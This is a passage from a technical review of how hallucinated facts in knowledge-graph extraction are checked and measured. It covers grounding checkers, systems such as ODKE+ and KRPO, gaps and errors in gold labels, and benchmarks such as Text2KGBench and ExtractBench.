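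*The Constraint Tax* (2026) concludes that constraints help when they remove syntax errors without disrupting the model's work on the task, and hurt when they turn visible format errors into wrong answers in a valid format. Constraints are less likely to disrupt extraction models such as GenIE, because these models have trained on the exact output format and should already give valid tokens most of the probability. But they can still force a wrong answer whenever a page mentions someone who is missing from the knowledge base. An unconstrained draft written first could identify Peter Blackburn as a journalist, but the final output would still name the wrong man unless the constraint allowed "no entry".

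## Checking each extracted fact against its source

A grounding check tests whether the source supports each extracted triple. Because it runs on the finished output, it doesn't require access to the model's weights, as training does, or control over its next-token choices, as constrained decoding does. Developers can therefore add one to a commercial model that they cannot retrain.

The usual check turns a triple into a sentence, such as "Albert Einstein has Swiss nationality", and runs a second model on that sentence and the source passage. The system keeps the triple only if the second model finds that the passage supports the sentence. Whitehouse and colleagues used the same test to clean their training labels. *TRIAGE* describes a version in which an entailment model assigns one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. The source sentence about Einstein's birth in Ulm doesn't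 show whether he was Swiss, so the correct label is neutral. A check that dropped only contradicted triples would keep this one, along with most other additions.

Some tests take less computation but don't measure whether the source supports a fact. *TRIAGE* also defines a confidence score, the geometric mean of the extractor's token probabilities for a triple. A fact that the model memorised in pretraining can score highly even if it isn't in the text. *Less is More* (2025) has a language model rate each triple's reliability without access to the source. This can remove implausible triples, but it can't identify true ones that are missing from the source.

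Another option is to have the extractor quote its evidence, then search the source for the quote. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a fuzzy string match. Excluding text that explained tables and figures, 1.44% of the quotes failed at a similarity threshold of 80 out of 100, and 0.63% failed at 70, so invented quotes were rare. But a string match doesn't test whether a real quote supports the triple attached to it.

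### ODKE+, from web page to knowledge base

Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2025), in *ODKE+*, describe a system that Apple has run since May 2025 to keep a large knowledge base up to date. It extracts facts from web sources, mainly Wikipedia, in five steps:

1. An initiator selects entities whose pages have recently changed.
2. A retriever fetches those pages.
3. Extractors propose facts. Hand-written patterns read Wikipedia's infoboxes, and a language model reads both infoboxes and ordinary text.
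4. A grounder, which is a second and lighter language model, checks each fact that the first model extracted.
5. A corroborator merges equivalent values, ranks the candidates and selects the most trustworthy.

The extractor's prompt lists only the ontology relations that suit the entity's type. For Felton Ross, a physician, these include date of birth, spouse, child and height in centimetres. The prompt also has an instruction not to infer facts or retrieve them from memory. This matters for Ross because the sample page omits his height and gives the number of his children but not their names.

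The grounder then receives the page and one proposed fact, such as (Felton Ross, date of birth, May 9, 1927), and labels the fact true or false. Khorshidi and colleagues write that the system first turns the triple into a sentence, although their sample prompt shows the triple itself. Only facts labeled true go on to the corroborator, which takes into account how often a value appears across sources, which extractor found it, that extractor's confidence score and how much supporting detail came with it.

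### What grounding and ranking each contributed

Khorshidi and colleagues report that grounding cut hallucinated extractions by 35%, leaving about two thirds of them in place. They don't say how common hallucinations were beforehand, so the number removed is unknown. They credit the larger gain to corroboration, which raised precision from 91% for the language model's raw output to 98.8% after ranking, reducing wrong facts from 90 to 12 per 1,000.

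It is unclear whether "raw" means before or after grounding, but ranking produced most of the 7.8-point gain either way. Ranking produced the whole gain if "raw" means after grounding. If it means before, grounding could have contributed at most about 3 points, because removing 35% of the 90 wrong facts leaves about 58 alongside 910 correct ones, a precision of 94%.

Ranking also tests whether other pages support a fact, rather than whether the source page states it. If an extractor produces a triple giving Einstein's Swiss nationality from a page that doesn't mention it, other pages will confirm the triple. That suits Apple's purpose of collecting true facts, but it doesn't make the triple faithful to the page. Ranking also helps less with facts that only one page states, which are common outside Wikipedia.

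Apple's staff audit about 2,000 randomly chosen triples each week, and the system must maintain a precision of at least 95% to stay in use. At 98.8% precision, a sample of that size would contain about 24 errors, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The same error rate across the 19 million facts the system has added would mean about 230,000 errors. Khorshidi and colleagues describe the audits as measuring factual accuracy, so a true fact may count as correct even if it wasn't in the source. The audits also cover only accepted facts, so they don't measure how many good ones the grounder rejected.

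### Three filters that need no second model

Tiwari and colleagues replaced the second model with rules about matching text. Their system extracts triples with three different prompts, and a triple is accepted if it passes any one of three filters:

- Filter 1 requires at least two of the prompts to have produced the triple, and both its subject and its object to match the text with a similarity of at least 0.9.
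- Filter 2 requires a quotation from the text, which must score at least 0.9 as evidence.
- Filter 3 is a fallback that uses fuzzy matching, with a threshold of 0.8 for the subject and 0.55 for the object.

Filter 2 gives a triple 0.40 if its subject, relation and object all appear in the quotation, 0.25 each for the subject and the object, and up to 0.10 for the overlap between the quotation and the whole text. A triple whose three parts don't all appear in the quotation can score at most 0.60, which is too low for the filter to accept. If the parts must match word for word, the filter would reject (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm), because the text has "born in" instead of "place of birth".

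Filter 3 adds 0.50 to a triple's score if the subject matches, 0.40 if the object matches, and up to 0.10 for the share of words that the triple and the text have in common. The table shows the results of filters 1 and 3 for triples from Tiwari and colleagues' version of the Einstein sentence, which also mentions his theory of relativity. These results assume that two prompts produced each triple. Similarity is calculated with one common formula, 1 minus the ratio of single-letter edits to the length of the longer word.

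| Triple | Object's closest match | Filter 1 | Filter 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm | "Ulm", 1.00 | Accept | 0.92 |
| Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss | "was", 0.40 | Reject | 0.51 |
| Albert Einstein, nationality, German | "Germany", 0.86 | Reject | 0.91 |
| Albert Einstein, place of death, Ulm | "Ulm", 1.00 | Accept | 0.92 |

The Swiss triple fails filters 1 and 2, even when the prompts agree on it, because the sentence contains nothing like "Swiss". At filter 3 it scores 0.51 from its subject alone. An acceptance threshold above 0.51 would reject it, but Tiwari and colleagues do not state the threshold.

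The false place of death gets the same score as the true place of birth. Like any search for names, the filters barely test the relation. Filters 1 and 2 may also be redundant, because any triple that passes either of them has a matching subject and object, so it scores at least 0.90 at filter 3. If filter 3's threshold is 0.9 or lower, neither agreement between prompts nor quoted evidence affects which triples the system accepts.

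### Results on Text2KGBench

Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on both halves of Text2KGBench. Using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it had the highest F1 in all 19 domains of DBpedia-WebNLG and in 7 of the 10 domains of Wikidata-TekGen. But the four baselines were weak. Alpaca-LoRA and Vicuna both build on the first LLaMA model, from 2023, and the other two were T5-large and ChatGLM-6B. Tiwari and colleagues left out ODKE+ because Apple had not released its code or full prompts. They also fine-tuned their model on the benchmark's training data for two of the three prompts, so the results don't show how well the method works with a model that can't be fine-tuned.

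The ablation is more informative. The table shows average scores with and without the validator, using the benchmark's own hallucination measures, which the next sections examine. A subject or object counts as hallucinated if the benchmark could not match it to the text.

| | F1 | Hallucinated subjects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-WebNLG, no validator | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
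| DBpedia-WebNLG, validator | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Wikidata-TekGen, no validator | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Wikidata-TekGen, validator | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The gain in F1 is modest, and dropping one prompt achieved much of it. Without the prompt that requires quoted evidence, the other two reached an F1 of 0.68 on DBpedia-WebNLG with no validator. On Wikidata-TekGen, a single prompt matched the full system's 0.54.

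The share of triples with hallucinated subjects was higher with the validator than without it. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to filter 3 keeping triples with loosely matched subjects. But a filter only removes triples, so the share can rise only if the filter removes a larger proportion of triples with good subjects than of those with hallucinated ones. If the averages can be treated as shares of a single pool, the rise from 9% to 12% means that the validator discarded at least a quarter of all triples, and the rise from 10% to 17% means that it discarded at least two fifths.

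### Using entailment to improve the prompt

A check can also help the extractor make fewer mistakes in the first place. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Restoration-driven Prompt Optimization*, use entailment judgments to rewrite the extraction prompt, without labelled data or any change to the extractor's weights. The method, KRPO, is for open extraction. A language model turns each triple back into a sentence, and an entailment check scores that sentence against the source:

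- 1 if the source entails it
- 0 if the result is neutral
- −0.5 if the source contradicts it

The model then writes feedback on its triples and uses the feedback from five texts to draft a new prompt. The system extracts from the same five texts again and keeps the new prompt only if the total score rises.

One example sentence says that the first Pontiac Rageous, a car, was produced in Detroit, Michigan, in 1997. With the initial prompt, the model extracted three triples, including (Pontiac Rageous, state, Michigan). This triple became "The Pontiac Rageous is associated with the state of Michigan" when converted back into text, and the checker labelled it neutral. The rewritten prompt included an instruction to avoid relations that the text doesn't explicitly state. The model then extracted four triples, all labelled entailed, and correctly attached the state to Detroit. The total score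 rose from 2 to 4.

This total is a flawed measure of hallucination because neutral triples score 0, and most unsupported additions are neutral. A prompt that produces four entailed triples and three neutral ones scores 4, while one that produces only three entailed triples scores 3. The written feedback may still discourage neutral triples, but the rule for choosing a prompt does not. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that summing the scores may encourage redundant triples. On REBEL, GPT-4o-mini wrote 5.67 triples per text with KRPO, compared with 4.40 for the strongest earlier method and 4.00 in the reference data.

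With GPT-4o-mini, KRPO's prompt optimisation raised F1 under the strictest matching rule from 66.7% to 69.0% on WebNLG, from 44.1% to 45.6% on REBEL and from 61.2% to 61.8% on Wiki-NRE. KRPO also maps differently worded relations to a single form, and removing that step lowered the scores by 4 to 9 points. On Wiki-NRE, 94% of KRPO's triples were entailed, compared with 76% of the earlier method's. But the self-evaluation that guided the prompt optimisation also produced these two percentages, so they don't independently show that KRPO's triples are more faithful.

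### Errors that the extractor and checker share

Adding a second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that each of two checkers accepts 20% of unsupported triples, and a triple needs approval from both. If their errors are independent, 4% of unsupported triples get through, but if they always make the same errors, 20% do, the same as with one checker.

Agreement between outputs of one model is the weakest form of this evidence. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions answered without documents, and separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on agreement scored 0.88 on the varying errors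 but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Tiwari and colleagues' agreement rule has the same problem, since all three prompts use versions of one model.

Using a different model as the checker helps, but studies disagree on how much. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging pairs of responses, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. These tasks differ from grounding, where the checker is given the source.

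Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that large models, even when given the source, tend to accept true statements that it doesn't contain. An extractor is likely to add such statements from memory, so the checker may be least reliable on the additions that most need checking.

### Supported triples that a check discards

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) kept a triple only if two models from different families, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, both approved it. This removed 1,843 of the 8,000 triples taken from a textbook, or 23%. The paper calls the removed triples faulty but doesn't report how many of them the textbook supported. Requiring two approvals catches more errors than using a single checker, but it also rejects a good triple whenever either model misjudges it.

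Whether a checker is worth using depends on how common hallucinations are. *A Tale of Two Graphs* found problems in 2.4% of its extracted triples. Suppose a checker catches 80% of bad triples and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 triples at that 2.4% rate, it would remove 19 bad ones and 49 good ones, which is too many good ones to be worthwhile. If 30% of the triples were bad, as might happen with a weak extractor on raw web pages, the same checker would be well worth using, because it would remove 240 bad ones and only 35 good ones.

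Even strong checkers are not fully reliable. *EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to judge whether Wikipedia passages supported changes to Wikidata, and compared its answers with human judgments on 500 triple-passage pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.74 and 0.79 overall. If half of the pairs were supported, a kappa of 0.77 would mean that the model and the human judges disagreed on about one pair in nine.

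Developers can set the check to favor recall instead. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) prompts the checker to reject only triples that the text clearly contradicts or does not support at all. The checker keeps partly supported triples with lower confidence, unless the user turns on a strict mode. This preserves reasonable inferences, but also triples that make broader claims than the evidence supports.

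A weak checker can make results worse than having no checker. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?*, used GPT-4o-mini to extract triples and Llama 2 7B to check them. They trained the checker on gold triples and on copies with the object replaced. This is much like the training of CGT's output filter, except that the checker is a separate model. The table gives F1 based on similarity of meaning.

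| Checker | REBEL sample | SciERC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2, untrained | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2, trained | 58.0% | 72.8% |

On SciERC, the untrained checker lowered F1 by almost five points, and training it gave only a small improvement over having no checker. Current models should do better untrained than Llama 2 did. The result still shows that developers who can't retrain their extractor can train a small checker to go with it.

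### Cost

Checking each triple in a separate call means processing the source again each time. For a 1,500-token page with 20 triples, that takes 30,000 tokens of source text, compared with 1,500 if the checker judges all the triples in one call. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* validates up to 40 items per call. Apple uses a lighter model for grounding, and Khorshidi and colleagues write that it adds no significant delay.

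A smaller model can check facts nearly as well as a large language model. When Jing and colleagues replaced their language model judge with DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller entailment model, strict F1 fell by at most one point. KRPO as a whole used 6.3% more tokens per text than the earlier method, and developers can reuse the finished prompt. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and cheaper models built for scoring tended to make the same mistakes, so a cheaper judge's errors aren't necessarily independent of a language model's.

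### Whether a check replaces joint training

Like CGT's filter, a check can't recover facts that the extractor missed. The number of false triples it lets through also depends on how many the extractor produces. Suppose 900 of 1,000 web sentences contain no facts, and a checker wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported triples. Whitehouse and colleagues' REBEL model produced triples for every fact-free sentence, so at one triple per sentence, about 90 false triples would remain after the check. Their WebIE model produced triples for about 12% of such sentences, which would leave about 11. Training on negative examples therefore still helps even with a good checker, unless the false triples that the trained model still produces are much harder to detect.

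The case for training on entity linking is different because many checks don't cover linking errors. Given the sentence "Obama was born in Honolulu", a grounder will accept (Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). If a later program links "Obama" to the Japanese city, the triple in the knowledge base is false. ODKE+ has this gap for web sources without unique identifiers, because it links their entities after grounding. A checker could catch the mistake if it received the linked entry's description along with the triple. A model that also outputs mention spans would make this easier, because the spans would identify which words to compare with the description.

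No study covered here tested the same checker on the output of both a plain extractor and one trained on linking, so it is unknown whether linking adds anything once a checker is in place. Whitehouse and colleagues' results don't establish that linking reduces unsupported triples even without a checker.

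## Scoring extractions against labelled web text

Like most results in this field, those of Whitehouse and colleagues are scores against gold labels, which measure hallucination only indirectly. Some supported triples match no label, and some unsupported ones match a wrong label. The share of a model's triples that are hallucinated is therefore

hallucinated share = 1 − precision − s + w

where s is the share of its triples that the text supports but no label matches, and w is the share that match a wrong label. A standard evaluation measures only precision. On the part of WebIE's test set that people checked, pretrained BART trained on WebIE had a precision of 57.00%. If w is small, anywhere from almost none to about 43% of its triples could be hallucinated.

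### How crowd workers checked WebIE's triples

Whitehouse and colleagues sampled about 21,000 triples from WebIE's 200 most common relations and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check them. All of these triples are in the test set, so no model trained on them. Three workers judged each triple. They first decided whether the subject and object were linked to the right Wikidata entries, and could open the original web page if the sentence was ambiguous. They then decided whether the sentence implied the relation.

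For the second part, workers were instructed to "use the sentence provided alone", without drawing on their own knowledge or considering whether the fact was true, and to answer no if they were unsure. The labels therefore measure faithfulness to the sentence rather than factual correctness.

Three workers voted on each triple, and the majority judged 92.1% valid. All three agreed on 99.4% of the subjects and 99.2% of the objects, but on only 76.1% of the relations. Votes on the other 23.9% of relations split two to one. Since the majority rejected only 7.9% of triples, it must have accepted at least 16% over one worker's objection. A model that leaves out one of these triples loses recall, even though one of the three workers also rejected it.

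Even 76.1% overstates the agreement, because workers who nearly always answer yes will often agree by chance. The published figures imply a Fleiss' kappa (the version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) between 0.16 and 0.40. Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, and a majority of three is more reliable than a single worker, but the workers still found it hard to agree on which triples to reject.

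The pretrained model's recall was 74.19% on the full test set, where most labels are automatic, and 65.91% on the part that workers checked. Wrong labels explain little of this gap, because removing the labels that workers rejected would have lowered the model's recall by at most about two points. The checked part also contains different sentences and fewer relations, so the gap is weak evidence about label quality.

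### Supported triples that have no label

The workers judged only the triples that the automatic process had proposed. A supported triple has no label if Wikidata lacks the fact, the linking program missed an entity, or the entailment filter wrongly discarded the triple. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a councillor was born in Ulm, and Wikidata has no birthplace for her. A model that correctly extracts the birthplace loses precision. If the sentence contains no other fact, it may be in the test set as a negative example, and the correct triple also lowers negative accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues do not estimate the size of this problem.

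Research on DocRED shows how many correct triples a dataset's labels can miss. DocRED's annotators saw a list of candidate triples, mostly from Wikidata, and could delete wrong ones or add missing ones. In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) had two experts label 96 of the documents from scratch by checking every pair of entities, at about half an hour per document. The new labels contained 3,308 triples, compared with DocRED's 1,214 for the same documents. The candidate lists had lacked 2,141 of the 3,308, and the original annotators had added only 47 of those missing triples.

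Scoring against fuller labels raised the precision of ATLOP, a relation classifier trained on DocRED, from 66.3% to 90.3% on the same documents, so about seven in ten of the extractions originally counted as errors were correct. Its recall fell from 59.1% to 29.5%. Four other models gained between 16 and 22 points of precision. These models made few unsupported claims but missed most of the facts, so scoring with the original labels had overstated both their error rate and their recall.

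DocRED had labels for about 42% of the triples whose relations are among Wikidata's most common, but only 32% of the rest. A correct triple with a less common relation was therefore more likely to count as an error.

WebIE's gap could be smaller than DocRED's because a single sentence has far fewer entity pairs than a DocRED document, which mentions 19.5 entities on average and gives annotators about 360 pairs to consider. It could also be larger, because web pages often describe people and companies that Wikidata barely covers, and WebIE's workers could not add anything.

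Similar gaps exist in datasets for models that write triples as text. *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) used language models to propose missing triples for a Mandarin test set and had three people check each one. This raised the number of gold triples from 663 to 1,391. The precision of mREBEL, a multilingual generative extractor, rose from 41.1% to 51.8%, while its recall fell from 44.8% to 23.0%.

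### When missing labels favor the wrong method

Missing test labels make comparisons between models unfair because they lower some models' measured precision more than others'. A model trained on incomplete labels learns to omit the same kinds of fact that the test labels omit, so it loses less precision than a model trained on more complete labels. Heng and colleagues trained AutoRE, an extractor based on a large language model, on Re-DocRED and on a version with 29% more triples, then tested both models on the original test labels and on similarly expanded ones.

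| Training labels | Precision, original test | Precision, expanded test | Recall, original test | Recall, expanded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6% | 66.6% | 48.3% | 38.2% |
| Expanded | 47.5% | 65.9% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

On the original test, the second model appears to hallucinate far more than the first. On the expanded test, the two are about equally precise and the second finds many more facts. The expanded test somewhat favors the second model, because Heng and colleagues expanded both the training and test labels with the same rules, such as adding the reverse of a relation. Even so, the labels can account for almost all of an 18-point difference in precision.

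Missing labels can also reward a model for deleting correct triples, as in Sun's reinforcement learning experiment. Sun found the same effect without training when testing GPT-5.2 on DocRED with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Of the 6,942 triples deleted in the revision, 14% were correct by DocRED's labels and 31% by Re-DocRED's fuller labels. The revision as a whole raised F1 by 0.027 on DocRED's labels but lowered it by 0.017 on Re-DocRED's. Almost half of the apparent gain on DocRED came from the revised output containing fewer names that the scoring program could not match to an entity, not from the deletions.

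Sun also tried telling the model which logical rules its triples broke. Of the eight methods compared, this one ranked fifth when scored against DocRED's labels and first when scored against Re-DocRED's, although the predictions were identical.

### Labels that follow one dataset's conventions

Two datasets can share a relation name but label similar sentences differently. Huang, He and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Is There a One-Model-Fits-All Approach to Information Extraction?* by training a relation model on each of several datasets and testing it on the others. They counted only relations that both datasets used, and only test sentences similar to those in training. On NYT10, a set of news sentences, the model trained on NYT10 reached an F1 of 89.7%, while the one trained on CoNLL04 reached 10.2%.

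Differences in the text could still explain part of that gap, so a second experiment kept the text fixed. The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on all the datasets together, with the dataset's name in each prompt. They then replaced that name with another dataset's, leaving the sentence and instructions unchanged. Average F1 fell by 12.6 points for entities and 3.5 points for relations. The lost points depended on knowing how a particular dataset's annotators worked rather than on what the sentence supported.

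General-purpose models lose such points because they have not trained on the dataset. GPT-4 scored only 20.1% on NYT10 with four worked examples in the prompt. Newer models extract better, but a relation's name does not specify which cases a given team of annotators included. A low score for a model without that training is therefore weak evidence of hallucination.

### Precision when most sentences contain no facts

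Precision also depends on how many test sentences contain no facts. Suppose a model writes one triple for every sentence that contains a fact, and 80% of these triples are correct. It also writes one false triple for 6% of the sentences that contain no facts.

- If 500 of 1,000 sentences are fact-free, the model writes 500 triples for the others, of which 400 are correct, and 30 false triples for the fact-free ones. Its precision is 400 ÷ 530, or about 75%.
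- If 900 are fact-free, it writes 100 triples for the others, of which 80 are correct, and 54 false triples for the fact-free ones. Its precision is 80 ÷ 154, or about 52%.

The model behaves identically in both cases. In general, if e is the share of sentences that are fact-free, and f is the share of those for which the model writes a false triple, then

precision = 0.8(1 − e) ÷ (1 − e + fe)

The second case is closer to WebIE's original crawl, where fewer than 10% of sentences still had a triple after filtering. The table shows the formula's results for several values of f.

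| Fact-free sentences given a false triple | Precision, 50% fact-free | Precision, 90% fact-free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 73% |
| 6% | 75% | 52% |
| 12% | 71% | 38% |
| 24% | 65% | 25% |

The last three rates are realistic, because Whitehouse and colleagues' pretrained models had rates between about 6% and 24% when trained on WebIE, with or without REBEL.

A balanced test can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model gets 85% of its triples right on sentences with facts but writes a false triple for 12% of sentences without facts. Its precision is about 76% when half the sentences have no facts, slightly better than the first model's 75%, but drops to about 41% when 90% have none, well below the first model's 52%.

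Missing labels also matter more on such text. If a third of the 54 apparently false triples were true but missing from Wikidata, 98 of the 154 triples would have support, or 64% instead of 52%.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reporting results separately for the two kinds of sentence, so that readers can calculate precision for their own mix of the two. Negative accuracy gives readers only part of the information they need for this, because it counts sentences instead of triples. A model that produces five false triples for one sentence gets the same negative accuracy as a model that produces only one.

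### Why negative accuracy needs a second measure

The earlier Hindi result, where the model got high negative accuracy by writing very little, is from Whitehouse and colleagues' translated test set, which has about 9,000 sentences in each of four languages. A translation program produced a draft, two crowd workers corrected it, and a third chose the better version. The researchers tested mBART, a multilingual version of BART, which they had trained for extraction only in English. The table shows its results with restricted decoding.

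| Language | Precision | Recall | No output for sentences with facts | Negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.29% | 64.29% | 2.63% | 96.11% |
| French | 46.52% | 40.26% | 12.63% | 96.64% |
| Spanish | 45.13% | 38.89% | 12.80% | 96.97% |
| Portuguese | 44.15% | 36.61% | 14.82% | 97.22% |
| Hindi | 4.23% | 1.67% | 67.55% | 98.64% |

Negative accuracy rises down the table while every other result gets worse. The few correct Hindi triples mostly involved names that looked similar in English.

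Changing one setting produced the same pattern within a single language. mBART's input includes a token for the language of the text, and the Portuguese results above come from leaving this token set to English. Without restricted decoding, setting it to Portuguese raised negative accuracy from 96.91% to 98.21% but cut recall from 32.37% to 1.77%, because the model wrote nothing for 86.33% of sentences with facts.

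A simple remedy is to average negative accuracy with the share of fact-bearing sentences for which the model writes something. This gives 96.7% for English and 65.5% for Hindi. A model that never writes anything scores 50%, and so does one that always writes something, as the model trained only on REBEL did. The average measures only whether the model writes something for the right sentences, not whether what it writes is correct, so precision and recall are still necessary. In Hindi, about 96% of the triples that mBART wrote matched no gold triple.

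### Inventing a value and omitting one

A form-filling system can invent a value that the document doesn't supply or miss one that it does. Suppose a form has 20 fields and the document supplies values for 8. One model fills in all 8 correctly but invents values for 6 others. Another invents nothing but finds only 2 of the 8. Counting fields correctly left blank, both models get 14 fields right, for an accuracy of 70%, although the first adds six false values to a database and the second leaves out six true ones.

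*ExtractBench* counts hallucination and omission as separate kinds of error. A value that is present but wrong is a third kind, and malformed output is a fourth. *ExtractBench* also distinguishes a field that holds an explicit null from one that is missing from the output.

The benchmark has 35 PDF documents with 12,867 gold values entered by hand. Its developers tested six models that were current in early 2026. The table shows the share of fields each model got right, with every field in an invalid output counted as wrong.

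| Model | Valid outputs, of 35 | All documents | Credit agreements | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 6.9% | 85.4% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 5.5% | 84.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 5.2% | 80.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 4.0% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

These low totals mostly reflect missing or invalid outputs rather than hallucination. Financial filings with a 369-field schema account for 84% of the fields, and no model produced a valid output for any of these filings. The Claude models scored zero on credit agreements because Anthropic's software accepted at most 100 pages, and the agreements average 137. Other outputs failed because they contained a stray comma or were empty.

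In the published counts, the six models' 107 valid outputs contained 1,874 of the 18,516 fields, and 844 of those 1,874 (45%) passed. About 94% of the failed fields were therefore in invalid outputs. *ExtractBench* reports 72.9% accuracy in valid outputs, so it presumably counts fields differently there. Either way, the pass rates don't separate invented values from omitted or inaccurate ones, so they show that these models were unreliable on large forms, but not how often they made something up.

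The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 when the providers enforced the schema, partly because every provider's software rejected the schema for résumés. GPT-5's score on credit agreements also fell, from 86.9% to 70.0%. Newer models probably do better with both methods.

### Errors in the gold answers

Researchers can tell an invented value from an omitted one only if the gold answers correctly record which fields are empty, and often they don't. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, found "major errors" in the gold answers of every public structured-output dataset they examined. They work for Cleanlab, a company that develops software for detecting mistakes in model output, but their examples are easy to verify:

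- A message asks someone to return some practice questions before "the examination date, 18/01/1960". The gold answer records this as a date of birth.
- An advertisement invites people to sign up for a course "at 40567". The gold answer records the number as a ZIP code.
- A lease begins on 1 January 2006 and runs for nine years and two months. The gold answer for its end date is a legal clause instead of a date.

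The ZIP code in the gold answer is a hallucination. A model that correctly leaves the field empty appears to have omitted a value, while one that repeats the annotator's mistake gets credit. Other gold answers are only inconsistent with each other. In a set of financial texts, Louisiana and Oklahoma are "geopolitical entities" in one sentence and Texas is a "location" in another, so no model could learn a rule that satisfies both.

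Even a small rate of labelling errors can greatly lower a score that requires every field in a document to be right. If 1% of gold fields were wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model would be scored as fully correct on only 57% of documents with 56 fields.

Goh and Mueller corrected two of the public datasets, on financial text and personal information, and wrote two more. The table shows the results of two models on all four.

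| Dataset | GPT-5, fields correct | GPT-5, whole document correct | Gemini 3 Pro, fields correct | Gemini 3 Pro, whole document correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial text | 94.9% | 70.0% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Personal information | 97.9% | 46.0% | 97.9% | 44.0% |
| Insurance claims | 76.7% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| Data tables | 95.6% | 76.0% | 96.4% | 77.0% |

Field accuracy has the same weakness as negative accuracy. Most of the 56 personal information fields are empty in a typical document, so the 97.9% is less impressive than it looks. In one published example, only four fields have values, so leaving every field blank would be 93% accurate.

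Some of the remaining errors are clear hallucinations. In an insurance claim about a customer who slipped in a shop, the text identified no insured object, but GPT-4.1-mini created one with the identifier "OBJ-000001". In another case, it extracted "sex" from the phrase "sex education seminar" as a person's sex.

Some hallucinations may go uncounted even after the gold answers are corrected. Goh and Mueller found that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the gold answers, and they used strong models and manual inspection to find what needed correcting. If they looked mainly at cases where a model disagreed with the gold answer, they would have missed wrong gold answers that the models reproduced. Those cases still count as correct and are the w in the formula for the hallucinated share.

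## Measuring whether the source supports each fact

Gold labels have gaps, so researchers can instead compare each triple with its source text. A supported fact that is missing from Wikidata then doesn't count as an error. Some measures search the text for the triple's names or for a quotation, while others ask a language model or a person whether the text supports the triple. Many studies call the result a hallucination rate, whichever method they use.

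### Text2KGBench's three rates

Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Text2KGBench*, defined measures of hallucination for extraction with a given ontology. Each rate is a share of the extracted triples:

- Subject hallucination is the share whose subject does not match anything in the source text.
- Object hallucination is the share whose object does not match anything in the source text.
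- Relation hallucination is the share whose relation is not in the ontology.

Suppose an extractor produces five triples from the sentence "Albert Einstein, born in Ulm, Germany, in 1879, was a theoretical physicist". The ontology contains every relation in these triples except "hailed from".

| Output triple | Flag | Does the sentence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm | None | Yes |
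| Albert Einstein, place of death, Ulm | None | No |
| Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss | Object | No |
| Hermann Einstein, child, Albert Einstein | Subject | No |
| Albert Einstein, hailed from, Ulm | Relation | Yes |

Each rate is one in five, or 20%. Together, the measures flag three of the five triples. The sentence also fails to support three, but not the same three. The measures flag "hailed from", which the sentence supports, and miss the false place of death.

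Ontology conformance is the percentage of triples whose relation is in the ontology. Relation hallucination is 100% minus ontology conformance, so reporting both adds no information.

*TextMineX* (2025), which extracts facts from reports on clearing landmines, combines the checks into a single rate. It flags a triple if its subject or object does not appear as unbroken text in the report, or if its relation is not in the ontology. For the Einstein example, this rate would be 60%, compared with 20% for each of the separate rates.

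Mistakes in the gold triples cannot affect the subject and object hallucination scores. This is a clear advantage on this benchmark, because Plu, Escobar and colleagues (2025), in *Text2KGBench-LettrIA*, found shortcomings in the quality of the original data and produced a refined version.

### Names that correctly replace a pronoun

If the sentence comes from a page about Einstein and begins with "He" instead of his name, a good extractor still writes "Albert Einstein" as the subject, but an exact search of the sentence can't find that name. For the same five triples, measured subject hallucination rises from 20% to 100% and object hallucination from 20% to 40%, even though the extractor is just as faithful as before.

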